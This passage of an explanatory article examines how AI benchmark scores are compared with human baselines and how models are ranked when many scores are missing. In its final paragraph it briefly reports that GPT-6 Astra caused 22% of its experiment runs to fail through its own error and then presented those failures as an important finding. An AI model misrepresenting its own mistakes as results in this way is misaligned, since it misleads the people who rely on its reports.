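Nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues estimate p. They start with public results from school tests, reasoning tests and a large British health study. A language model uses written criteria to rate how much of each ability each question requires. The researchers then give language models the question, the share of participants who answered it correctly and a description of those participants, and ask them to estimate how the world's population would do, taking into account age, schooling,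 language and other differences.

The researchers checked this method by asking models to predict the results of a full group of test-takers from those of a subgroup, such as the younger test-takers. On ICAR, a set of reasoning tests, the predictions were off by an average of 3.0 to 4.3 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for the subgroup's unadjusted results.

The models did much worse on TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science for schoolchildren. Their average error was 12 to 16 points, and their predictions had a correlation of only about 0.5 to 0.7 with the actual results. The unadjusted subgroup results had a correlation of about 0.83, so the models' adjustments seem to have worsened the estimates of which questions are hardest. Estimating results for the whole world requires more extrapolation than either of these checks, because in both checks the full group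 included the subgroup and had taken the same test.

The scales also need different bases. Romero and colleagues estimate a base of about 5.1 for knowledge and 32 for volume (handling large amounts of material). At level 3, one person in 133 would succeed on knowledge but only about one in 33,000 on volume. For comprehension, the base is close to 1, so the levels barely correspond to differences in how many people succeed, and the scale can't yet be used to rank anyone.

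Multiple-choice questions can't reach the higher levels unless the researchers correct for guessing. If everyone guessed on a question with four options, about 25% would still be right, which puts the question at level 0.6 with a base of 10.

To make the scales reliable, researchers would need people's results on individual questions, along with details such as age, education and country. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that such public data are rare. They also warn that language models have Western biases and that the models' errors grew with cultural distance. The most useful next step would be to test people in countries that the current data cover poorly and compare their results with the models' estimates.

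Even accurate scales wouldn't suit every purpose. Very few people in the world can answer a graduate-level chemistry question, mainly because few have studied chemistry. A system that performs at a level only one person in 10,000 reaches on such questions may still be worse than most chemists, so a laboratory deciding whether to rely on it would need a baseline from chemists.

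## Measuring the gap between a model and people

If a model scores 93% on a benchmark and people score 81%, the model is 12 points ahead, scores 15% higher and makes 63% fewer mistakes. The benchmarks on which a model seems furthest ahead can depend on which of these measures is used.

### Five measures

Let m be the model's score, h the human score and c the expected score from random guessing, all as fractions between 0 and 1.

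| Measure | Formula | GPQA Diamond | ClockBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | m − h | +11.8 points | −39.5 points |
| Ratio | m / h | 1.15 | 0.56 |
| Chance-corrected ratio | (m − c) / (h − c) | 1.21 | Not needed |
| Error ratio | (1 − m) / (1 − h) | 0.37 | 5.0 |
| Log-odds difference | ln(m / (1 − m)) − ln(h / (1 − h)) | +1.12 | −2.18 |

The scores come from Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index. On GPQA Diamond, the best models reached 93% in 2025, compared with 81.2% for the experts who checked the questions. Each question has four options, so c is 25%. On ClockBench, which tests whether models can read analog clocks, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read 50.6% correctly and people read 90.1%. A random guess at the time is almost never right, so c is close to 0.

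The *difference* is the easiest measure to understand, but it counts a point the same everywhere on the scale. Going from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of a model's errors, while going from 94% to 99% removes five sixths of them. The human score also limits how far ahead a model can get. On GPQA Diamond, a perfect model would lead by only 18.8 points.

The *ratio* treats a score of 0 as no ability, but guessing on a multiple-choice test usually scores above 0. Someone guessing on GPQA Diamond would get 31% of the human score. On a yes-or-no test where people score 90.1%, flipping a coin would get 55% of the human score, almost the same as GPT-5.4's 56% on ClockBench. The ratio also depends on whether it is calculated from successes or failures. If people score 90% and a model scores 94.5%, the model has 5% more successes but 45% fewer failures.

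The *chance-corrected ratio* assumes that test-takers know some answers and guess the rest at random, with a chance c of being right. Someone who knows a share k of the answers then scores k + (1 − k)c on average, so k = (score − c) / (1 − c). For GPQA Diamond, k is 90.7% for the model and 74.9% for the experts, a ratio of 1.21. The assumption fails when people can rule out some of the options, because their guesses are then better than random.

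This measure also becomes unstable when people score close to chance. In the image study described earlier, participants scored 60.6% on a two-option version of V\*. A model that scored 80% would have a chance-corrected ratio of 2.8, but the ratio would fall to 2.6 if people had scored one percentage point higher.

The *error ratio* is useful when mistakes have serious consequences. On ClockBench, GPT-5.4 misreads clocks five times as often as people do. Correcting for guessing doesn't change this ratio, because the correction divides both error rates by the same 1 − c. But when people score near 100%, a small change in their score changes the ratio a lot. Stanford HAI gives the human score on ClockBench as 90.1% in the text and 90.7% in the chart, and the second figure would raise the ratio from 5.0 to 5.3.

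Faulty questions distort the error ratio too. If the answer key were wrong for 5% of GPQA Diamond's questions, and both the model and the experts were marked wrong on them, the error ratio on the sound questions would be 0.14 instead of 0.37.

The *log-odds difference* compares how many right answers a model and people give for every wrong one. On GPQA Diamond, the model gives 13.3 and the experts give 4.3. The ratio of these numbers is about 3.1, and its natural logarithm, the log-odds difference, is about 1.12. This measure fits the formula that Truong and colleagues used to find faulty questions, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on ability minus difficulty. If all the questions are equally hard, subtracting the log-odds cancels the difficulty and leaves the difference in ability.

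Real tests mix easy and hard questions, which makes the log-odds difference smaller than the difference in ability. The log-odds difference is also hard to explain to most readers, and it is infinite if either the model or the human group scores 0% or 100%. People scored 100% on the SuperGLUE task COPA, so neither the log-odds difference nor the error ratio has a usable value there.

None of the five measures reflects how bad the mistakes are. When people misread a clock on ClockBench, their median error was three minutes, while the models' median errors ranged from about one to three hours. A model whose mistakes were usually only a few minutes off could have the same accuracy as GPT-5.4 and be much more useful.

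### Two benchmarks that change places

Suppose a model beats people on two benchmarks. Benchmark A has open-ended questions, so guessing earns nothing. People score 50% and the model scores 60%. Benchmark B has yes-or-no questions. People score 90% and the model scores 99%.

| Measure | Benchmark A | Benchmark B | Larger lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | +10 points | +9 points | A |
| Ratio | 1.20 | 1.10 | A |
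| Chance-corrected ratio | 1.20 | 1.23 | B |
| Error ratio | 0.80 | 0.10 | B |
| Log-odds difference | +0.41 | +2.40 | B |

A writer could use the difference to show that AI had made most progress on A, or the error ratio to show that it had made most progress on B. A company automating the work in B would probably care most about errors, since the model makes a tenth as many as people do. If the company earns a fixed amount for each correct answer, the difference matters more, and the model is worth slightly more on A.

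A table that gives the original model and human scores lets readers calculate any of these measures. If a chart shows only a ratio, readers need the human score to calculate the others.

### The AI Index chart

A chart in the 2026 AI Index compares AI with people on 11 benchmarks, from the image test ImageNet to SWE-bench Verified. For each year, Stanford HAI divides the best model's score by the human baseline, so 100% means the model matched people.

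Setting the human score to 100% puts very different tests on one chart, but the heights of the lines are hard to compare. On GPQA Diamond, where the experts scored 81.2%, a perfect model would reach 123%. If people had scored 95%, a perfect model would reach only 105%. A line far above 100% may therefore mean only that people found the test difficult. Lines for tests with few answer options also start higher, because Stanford HAI doesn't subtract the score expected from guessing.

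The 100% line also represents different people on different benchmarks. On MMMU, the best model of early 2026 reached 99.5% of the best students' score but 107% of the middle score. The chart therefore shows the model below or above people depending on which students Stanford HAI chose for the 100% line.

A model can also score close to 100% of the human baseline and still fail noticeably more often than people. On the computer-use test OSWorld, the best agent succeeded on 66.3% of tasks, which Stanford HAI describes as within 6 points of people. If people succeeded on 72.3%, the agent's score would be 92% of the human baseline, but it would fail 22% more often than people.

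### SWE-bench Verified's missing baseline

According to the chapter's text, performance on SWE-bench Verified "rose from approximately 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025". But the same chapter reports a top leaderboard score of 76.8% in February 2026, for Claude Opus 4.5. These statements can both be right only if the 60% and 100% figures are percentages of a human baseline that is itself well below 100%.

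Stanford HAI doesn't say what its human baseline for SWE-bench Verified is. The appendix to the full report, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), says that model scores come from leaderboards, public repositories and company announcements, but it doesn't name the human baseline. The chapter's list of works cited doesn't include the SWE-bench paper. The report links to a folder of raw chart data, which may identify the baseline.

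The possible baselines lead to very different conclusions:

| Human baseline | What 76.8% becomes | The 2024 score that "60%" implies |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 77% | 60% |
| 80% | 96% | 48% |
| 76.8% | 100% | 46% |
| 68% | 113% | 41% |

The most natural baseline is 100%, because the original human fixes all pass the tests. Against this baseline, the best agent would be at only 77%. But the 100% represents the successful work of many contributors, who could revise their code after feedback, so it isn't a typical programmer's score.

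If "close to 100%" means at least 95%, a top score of 76.8% implies a human baseline between 76.8% and 80.8%. The chart may use a slightly higher company-reported score, since Stanford HAI also lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 77.2%, but this would hardly change the range. Programmers who attempted the tasks could have scored in this range, but without a source, readers can't check who they were or how much time they had.

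The 68% in the last row comes from METR's study of code review, in which maintainers accepted about that share of 47 of the original human fixes without knowing who had written them. Dividing 76.8% by this figure would wrongly make the best agent look superhuman, because the human code was held to a stricter standard. It had to satisfy a maintainer, while the agents' code only had to pass automated tests.

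### How the baseline disappeared

The full report's list of top takeaways mentions the baseline, though awkwardly, in describing a rise from 60% to "near 100% of meeting the human baseline in a single year". Stanford HAI's summary page leaves out the baseline, and OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report* repeats the shortened sentence. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) likewise reports a jump "from 60 to nearly 100 percent".

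A score of 76.8% means that 384 of the benchmark's 500 tasks were solved and 116 were not. Without the baseline, most readers will conclude that agents had solved nearly all of the tasks by the end of 2025.

Newer models have made the mistake harder to notice. In June, Digital Applied (2026) found Claude Fable 5 at the top of a third-party leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, with 95.0%. Someone who checks the claim against a recent leaderboard may therefore think it was right about 2025. The article *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, also from June, describes models as reaching nearly 100 percent on SWE-bench and its variants, possibly because the problems were in their training data. This could refer to the newer scores rather than repeat the AI Index's claim.

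Anyone who publishes a human-normalized score can prevent this by writing the original score beside it, as in "76.8%, or 96% of a human baseline of 80%". If someone later quotes only half of the phrase, the remaining number will still be a real score.

### Uncertainty in the human score

A human baseline is an estimate, and its error affects every gap calculated from it. If the model's score m and the human score h have independent errors, with standard errors s_m and s_h, the difference m − h has a standard error of √(s_m² + s_h²), and the ratio m / h has a standard error of about (m / h) × √((s_m / m)² + (s_h / h)²).

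The human part is often larger because testing people is expensive, and it is easy to underestimate. In the earlier example, five people scored 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, an average of 70%. Suppose each of them answered 100 questions, and a model scores 75%, which we treat as exact for simplicity.

If the 500 human answers were independent, the standard error would be √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or 2.0 points, and the model's 5-point lead would have a 95% interval from about 1 to 9 points. This would look like good evidence that the model is better than the average person.

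But answers from the same person aren't independent, and the study sampled only five people. Their scores have a standard deviation of 15.8 points, so the standard error of the average is 15.8 / √5, or 7.1 points. With so few people, the usual multiplier of 1.96 rises to 2.78, which gives a margin of about 20 points. The model's lead could be anywhere from −15 to +25 points. Giving the same five people more questions would barely reduce the margin, but testing 50 people with a similar spread would cut it to about 4.5 points.

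In its study, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by the 68% rate for human code, so a model with 34% would score 50% of the human baseline. METR's confidence intervals leave out the uncertainty in the 68%. That figure comes from 47 fixes, so it has a standard error of about 6.8 points and a 95% interval from 55% to 81%. Even if the model's 34% were exact, its normalized score could range from 42% to 62% across that interval.

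The model's own score is uncertain too. If its 34% came from all 95 tasks in the study, the interval for the normalized score would be 36% to 64% without the uncertainty in the human score and 33% to 67% with it. The wider interval treats the two samples as independent, although they share some tasks.

Uncertainty in the human baseline matters most for claims that a model has reached human level, and much less for comparing models with each other. If the true human figure were 60% instead of 68%, every model's normalized score would rise by the same 13%, so their order would not change.

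Normalizing can also affect which results are statistically significant. Before dividing by the human baseline, METR found that scores from the automated tests rose 15.5 points a year faster than acceptance by maintainers, with a standard error of 4.6. After normalization, the difference was 9.6 points a year with a standard error of 5.5, no longer significant at the usual 95% level. The average gap between the two measures fell from 34.9 to 24.2 points but remained clear.

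The original scores show how often a maintainer would accept an agent's code, while the normalized scores account for maintainers also rejecting a lot of human code. METR cautions that even the normalized scores don't compare people and AI under equal conditions, because the agents had one attempt and human developers usually revise their work after feedback.

### The best model and the average person

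The AI Index chart uses the best model of each year. Comparing the best model with an average person favors the model, even if models and people are equally capable as groups. For example, if five models had the same scores as the five people above, from 50% to 90%, the best model would score 90%, which is higher than the people's average.

| Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|
| Best model and average person | +20 points |
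| Average model and average person | 0 points |
| Best model and best person | 0 points |
| Average model and best person | −20 points |

The advantage grows with the number of models. If developers released 50 more models of the same typical quality, the best score would probably rise, because a few would be better than the rest and some would score higher by chance. The human average would not change.

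It still makes sense to use the best model in the comparison, because a company can run thousands of copies of it but can't hire thousands of copies of its best employee. If the company would otherwise hire a typical worker, the right comparison is between the best model and the average worker. But a claim that AI has surpassed human ability also requires a comparison with the best people. The experts' 81.2% on GPQA Diamond, for example, is an average, and some of them probably did much better.

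### The precedent of Atari games

AI researchers were already using human-normalized scores for video games a decade ago. Game scores have no natural maximum, so a thousand points can be excellent in one game and terrible in another. To compare results across 49 Atari games, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015), in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, used the chance-corrected ratio:

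normalized score = 100% × (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

The random score came from a program that pressed buttons at random. The human score came from a professional games tester who had practiced each game for about two hours. The researchers counted 75% of the tester's score as human level, and their agent, DQN, reached it in 29 games.

In Breakout, where the player breaks bricks with a bouncing ball, random play scored 1.7 points, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2. DQN's normalized score was therefore 399.5 / 30.1, or 1,327%. In Montezuma's Revenge, which requires long exploration before the first reward, DQN scored 0%. The average of these two results is 664%, even though DQN failed completely at one of the games, so researchers often report the median across games, which is less affected by a few very high scores.

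In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) objected to the choice of human player. They proposed using human world records as the baseline and argued that earlier claims of superhuman performance might be wrong. The record in Breakout is 864 points. With that as the human baseline, DQN's score in the game falls from 1,327% to 46%.

The record is a demanding standard, because it is the best game anyone has played, while DQN's 401.2 is an average over many games. DQN also had a limit of five minutes per game, which record holders didn't have. A fairer test of whether an agent is better than expert players would compare its average with theirs under the same time limit. Comparing the agent with the tester shows whether it plays better than a skilled person who has just learned the game.

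## Ranking models when most scores are missing

Suppose model A scores 90% on an easy test and has no score on a hard one, while model B scores 95% on the easy test and 40% on the hard one. A's average is 90% and B's is 67.5%. A table sorted by average puts A first, although B scored higher on the only test with results for both models. Without its score on the hard test, B would rank first.

Comparing models only on shared tests avoids this mistake but often leaves too little to compare. In the collection of 117 models described earlier, even the most widely reported benchmark covered both models in only 27% of pairs. Shared tests can also produce a circle, in which A beats B on one test, B beats C on another and C beats A on a third.

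Filling the empty cell with the hard test's average isn't much better. B has the only score on that test, so A would also get 40%, and its overall average would be 65%, only 2.5 points below B's. Filling the cell this way assumes that A is as good at hard questions as the models that took the hard test, which are often the strongest.

### The Rosetta Stone model

A better solution is equating, which places scores from tests of different difficulty on one common scale. Statisticians developed the technique to compare students who had taken different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply it to AI models with this formula:

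score = σ(α(C − D))

- C is the model's capability. Each model has a single value, which applies to every benchmark.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which controls how quickly scores rise with capability. A benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard questions has a low slope.
- σ is the function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%.

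The example is simple enough to fit by hand, with α set to 1 for both tests and the easy test's difficulty set to 0. C − D then equals the score's log-odds, ln(score / (1 − score)).

1. A scored 90% on the easy test, so its capability is ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20.
2. B scored 95%, so its capability is ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94.
3. B scored 40% on the hard test, and ln(0.40 / 0.60) = −0.41. The hard test's difficulty must be 0.41 above B's capability, at 3.35.
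4. A's predicted score on the hard test is σ(2.20 − 3.35), or 24%.

With 24% in the empty cell, A's average falls to 57 and B leads by 10.5 points.

The prediction is very uncertain. If each test has 200 questions, random error alone gives it a 95% interval from about 12% to 42%. The slope is also a guess, because one model's scores on both tests can't determine it. A's predicted score would be 13% with a slope of 2 for the hard test and 31% with a slope of 0.5. Scores from more models on both tests would show which slope fits best.

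Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. A program adjusts every capability, difficulty and slope until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. This usually takes a few seconds.

### Why the tests have to overlap

The zero point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change any predicted score, and neither does doubling them all and halving every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60, o1-mini at high effort at 2.16 and GPT-5 at high effort at 2.65. The value of 2.16 means little by itself, but it puts o1-mini about halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

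Placing two tests on the same scale requires models that took both. Suppose B's scores are removed from the example, and the hard test's only score is 30%, from a model called E. The hard test could then have any difficulty, and E could be far better or far worse than A. A program may still produce a ranking, because Ho and colleagues' method adds a small penalty for extreme values to keep the results stable, but that penalty would determine the order of A and E.

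Models that share no test can still be linked indirectly. If models A and B share one test, and B and E share another, B connects A to E, though every extra step adds error. New benchmarks tend to provide weak links because most models score near zero on them. The curve is almost flat near zero, so a score of 1% fits a wide range of difficulties. Ho and colleagues think this makes their method overestimate the difficulty of the newest tests.

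### When one ability isn't enough

Because each model has a single capability value, the formula predicts the same order of models on every benchmark. Real benchmarks mostly agree on the order. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, although one passage on Epoch AI's page swaps the last two figures. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.73 means that two benchmarks agree on the order of about 77% of pairs of models.

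Much of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. METR's time-horizon test, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete, covers models from 2019 to 2025, and nearly any test would rank the 2025 models first. Two benchmarks could correlate strongly across six years of models and still rank two models released in the same week differently, which is the comparison most buyers care about.

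The formula's errors show which models specialize. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its capability predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires understanding images, Gemini models tended to score higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis by Greg Burnham, who found a second pattern in the scores after general capability, strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, which he named "Claudiness".

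Missing scores make specialized models harder to rank. Suppose one model has a capability of 4 in coding and 2 in mathematics, while another has 3.5 in both. If the first model has scores on equal numbers of coding and mathematics tests, its estimated overall capability will be about 3, and it will rank below the second. If its developer reports only coding scores, the estimate will be about 4, and it will rank above the second.

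### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses this formula to calculate the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). By September 2026 the index covered 264 models and 59 benchmarks, up from 41 in an earlier version of Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself. Scores for another 32 come from outside leaderboards, and scores for the other 14, mostly older tests such as HellaSwag and MMLU, come from developers.

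The scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the current version uses a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best value. A model's ECI is the mean of those values.

Benchmarks don't count equally when estimating a model's ECI. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from an ECI of 140 to 150 should rise from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. If the two tests are equally noisy, a mid-range score on ARC-AGI carries about seven times as much information about a model's ECI as one on WeirdML, because the information grows with the square of the slope. Scores near the ceiling are also less informative. With typical noise, a score of 95% carries about a quarter as much information as one of 50%.

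Epoch AI makes several other choices that can push the results in a particular direction:

| Choice | How it may affect the ranking |
|---|---|
| Using developers' scores for older tests | Favors models whose developers published only their good results |
| Rescaling so that random guessing earns zero | Still gives some credit to models that only rule out wrong options |
| Rescaling for known errors in a benchmark | Holds strong models down on tests whose errors nobody has counted |
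| Taking the highest score across settings | Favors models that someone tested at many settings |
| Requiring at least four scores | Leaves out new, specialized and rarely tested models |

Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may publish only flattering results, and relies on its own tests and independent leaderboards to reduce this bias. The bias can be large for models that have neither. Suppose a model's scores vary around their predicted values with a standard deviation of 5 points, and its developer runs eight tests but publishes only the best four. The published scores will be about 3.6 points too high on average.

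A model that never knows the answer but can always eliminate two of four options will score 50% on average, which the correction for guessing lowers to 33%. Giving it this credit may be reasonable, since eliminating options takes some ability, but it makes multiple-choice scores higher than scores on open-ended tests of the same material.

*Known errors.* Epoch AI corrects the original FrontierMath scores for the error rates described earlier. If a model also has a score on version 2, Epoch AI ignores its original score. It can't correct for undiscovered errors in a benchmark, so these make the best models look less capable than they are.

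Epoch AI uses the highest score, to capture the upper end of a model's abilities. As calculated earlier, the highest score from six equally good effort levels will be about 1.9 points too high on average. An error of that size on all of a model's tests would raise its ECI by about 1 point for tests like WeirdML, or 0.4 points for tests like ARC-AGI, if the scores were mid-range.

Under the latest rules, the index ranks a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90% after rescaling. This prevents the index from ranking a model solely on tests that were far too easy or too hard for it. But when a model has only four such scores, a single unusual result can still move it a long way.

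These effects matter when the leading models are close. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports an ECI of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On a separate software engineering index, Fable leads 167 to 164. Fable's general ECI had risen to 166 by late October, according to Stewart. A model's ECI can change even without new tests of that model, because Epoch AI refits all models and benchmarks together whenever it adds data.

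A two-point lead is also small compared with the uncertainty. Epoch AI gives o3 an ECI of 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5. If the intervals for Astra and Fable 5.1 were similarly wide and their errors were independent, the original two-point gap could easily be due to chance. At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, two points is less than two months of progress by the leading models.

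The general index can't rank models in fields it barely covers. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* says the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34 to build a separate index. According to Stewart, the best open-weight model is about as good at cybersecurity as the best closed models were six or seven months earlier. That lag is longer than the four months Epoch AI estimates for general benchmarks.

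The distances between ECI scores are less certain than the order of the models. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that modelling assumptions determine these intervals, as they do for IQ. The objection is a good one, because a curve other than σ could fit the scores about as well and stretch some parts of the scale.

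Some evidence suggests that the scale reflects more than performance on the benchmarks used to fit it. Ho and colleagues compared their capability values with METR's time horizons, which they had not used in the fit. The values explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, while individual benchmarks explained a median of 62%. METR's time horizons are now one of the index's 59 benchmarks, so they are no longer an independent check.

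### Keeping every published score

Using more benchmarks adds information, but the extra scores may come from incompatible tests. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) examined this trade-off with 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. The scores cover only 10.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

Lin and Lin hid groups of related benchmarks, ranked the models from the remaining scores, and checked how well the ranking matched the hidden results. When they used only benchmarks from a selected set of ten, the average rank correlation was 0.804. Adding all the other available benchmarks raised it to 0.839 for the same models. The gain was similar, from 0.765 to 0.802, in a larger group that included models with fewer scores on the selected benchmarks.

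When Lin and Lin removed 38 benchmarks on which models had been tested under conflicting or unclear conditions, the gain fell to 0.024 and was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. But removing those benchmarks also improved the predictions. For the same models and hidden tests, the correlation for the full collection rose from 0.794 to 0.815. A compiler should therefore keep as many benchmarks as possible but be strict about test conditions.

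Filling empty cells with each benchmark's average and then extracting the main pattern gave a correlation of only 0.652 in the larger group. A similar method that used only the real scores reached 0.779. For models with at least three scores on the selected benchmarks, simply averaging how far each score was above or below its benchmark's mean gave 0.827, almost as good as equating. Equating is probably most useful when models share few tests.

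#### Duplicate tests

A large collection usually includes several versions of the same test, which gives that test extra weight. Suppose model X scores 80% in mathematics and 60% in coding, while model Y scores 65% and 70%. X has the higher average, 70% to 67.5%. If the table lists the coding test three times, Y has the higher average, 68.75% to 65%. Equating has the same problem, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight.

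Lin and Lin's remedy gives less weight to benchmarks whose descriptions are similar to others'. A language model turns each description into a list of numbers, and a program measures how similar the lists are. A benchmark's weight is 1 divided by the sum of its similarities to all the benchmarks, including itself. If a benchmark appears five times, each copy gets a weight of 1/5, so together they count as one benchmark.

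Giving each of five versions of a coding test a weight of 1/5 works well if every model has scores on all five. But suppose a model has only one of those scores, plus a score on an unrelated mathematics test with a weight of 1. Coding then makes up only 17% of its result, compared with half for a model that reported all five coding scores. A developer can therefore change how much a subject counts by choosing which versions of a test to report.

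Lin and Lin measured the effect by adding four copies of a benchmark and counting how many places each model moved in the ranking. A perfect method would keep every model in place.

| Share of the benchmark's scores repeated in each copy | Average movement, equal weights | Average movement, similarity weights |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 1.20 | 0.71 |
| 75% | 1.61 | 0.66 |
| 100% | 1.95 | 0.63 |

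When only a quarter of the scores were repeated, the remedy did slightly more harm than good. Real tables often have this little overlap. For 66 of the 148 benchmarks, at most a quarter of the models scored on it also had a score on the benchmark with the most similar description.

The solution is to calculate the weights separately for each model, using only the benchmarks it has scores for. The single coding score above would then get its full weight. In Lin and Lin's tests, this reduced the average movement at 25% overlap to 0.15 places. Separate weights make rankings more stable but not measurably more accurate, since none of the similarity weights clearly improved predictions of the hidden scores.

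### Running a chosen suite

Artificial Analysis avoids most missing scores by choosing a set of benchmarks and running them itself. If every model has a score on every benchmark, a weighted average is enough to rank them, and nobody has to estimate a benchmark's difficulty. The models also run under similar conditions.

The cost limits how many tests such an index can include. In *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, O'Shei (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 produced 275 million tokens on the index's nine evaluations, almost four times the median of competing models. Even Artificial Analysis has many gaps in its wider data. Lin and Lin found scores in 64.2% of the cells in a table of 605 configurations and 14 benchmarks.

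The choice of tests can also decide which model ranks first. OpenAI's launch post showed Claude Fable 5.1 ahead of GPT-6 Astra on this index. Less than a week later, Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that the widely repeated lead of 66 to 61 came from an outdated version of the index, and that the models were tied at 53 on the current one. The score of 65 that O'Shei gives Fable 5.2 in November and the 65.7 for Fable 5.1 in OpenAI's post may also come from different versions, so they don't show that the new model is slightly worse.

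Some benchmark suites deliberately favor certain kinds of work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design and finance. They left out fields such as government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly in software engineering, so a software company may prefer a lower-ranked model.

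A chosen suite of benchmarks works well for comparing current models under one set of rules. Equating is more useful for comparing models from different years, because it can include tests that no one runs on new models.

### Linking models across years

Comparisons across several years depend on a few benchmarks that have been run on both old and new models. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used an equating formula similar to the Rosetta Stone model to estimate how quickly AI had become cheaper for a given level of capability. The data included 4,605 scores for 782 models on 64 benchmarks.

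Only ten benchmarks could link models from before July 2024 to later ones. Each had at least ten scores on each side of that date, and its scores still varied enough among the newer models. Zhu fitted these ten "anchors" first and placed all the other benchmarks relative to them, so an error in an anchor affects the whole scale.

Developers supplied 40% of the scores on the anchors but only 19% of those on other benchmarks. The comparison across years therefore depends most on old scores that nobody can now check by rerunning the models under the original conditions. Even with recent results included, anyone who compiles a ranking without developers' scores may lose much of the link to older models.

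Zhu then tested whether each anchor worked the same way for models from different years. Six of the nine anchors Zhu could check showed differences between years. Contamination could explain this, but models from different years also differ in other ways.

Removing the six anchors hardly changed the order of the models. The rankings with and without them had a correlation of 0.998. But the distances between models changed enough to affect the estimated fall in prices:

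| How Zhu treated uncertainty in capability | Annual price fall, all ten anchors | Annual price fall, six removed |
|---|---|---|
| Draws from each model's range of plausible values | 40% | 29% |
| Adjusts uncertain values toward the average | 53% | 30% |
| Ignores the uncertainty | 59% | 32% |

In the first row, the difference between 40% and 29% could be due to chance. The differences in the other two rows were statistically significant.

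If three models have capabilities of 1, 2 and 4 on one scale and 1, 2 and 3 on another, their order is the same, but the improvement from the second to the third is twice as large on the first scale. Someone choosing the best model can use either scale, but estimates of how fast models improve, or how much a given improvement costs, will depend on which scale is used.

Missing scores also make estimates much less precise for some models than for others. In Zhu's data, the typical standard error for the least capable fifth of models was more than twice that for the most capable fifth, mainly because evaluators test leading models on more benchmarks. A chart of progress over several years may therefore be least reliable at its start.

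### Using only the order of the models

Rank-based methods use only the order of the models on each test, not the size of their scores. Lin and Lin cite Himmi and colleagues (2024), who handle missing scores by considering the complete rankings compatible with each incomplete one. Himmi and colleagues combine the results with a Borda count, which gives a model one point for each rival it beats.

In the opening example, B beats A on the easy test and earns 1 point. A's place on the hard test is unknown, so each model gets half a point there. B wins 1.5 to 0.5, without any estimate of difficulty or slope.

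Rank-based methods are useful when scores have different units or scales, such as percentages on one test and chess-like ratings on another. But a lead of 0.1 points counts as much as one of 40, so near-ties on a saturated test can strongly affect the ranking. These methods also don't prevent selective reporting, because a developer can still leave out the tests on which its model came last.

### Comparing the index with real work

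Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work, mentioned earlier, are a useful check on its index. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, in which six models attempted tasks such as designing graphics and planning research. People graded the output by the standards they would apply to an employee. A score of 65% means the work met 65% of the requirements, and 100% would mean Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model.

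In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% and were close on the index. But in November, Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the index.

One possible reason is that most benchmarks have answers that are easy to grade. In October the models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment. For example, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit too low in a pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A model that often makes such mistakes can still do well on benchmarks that specify the whole procedure.

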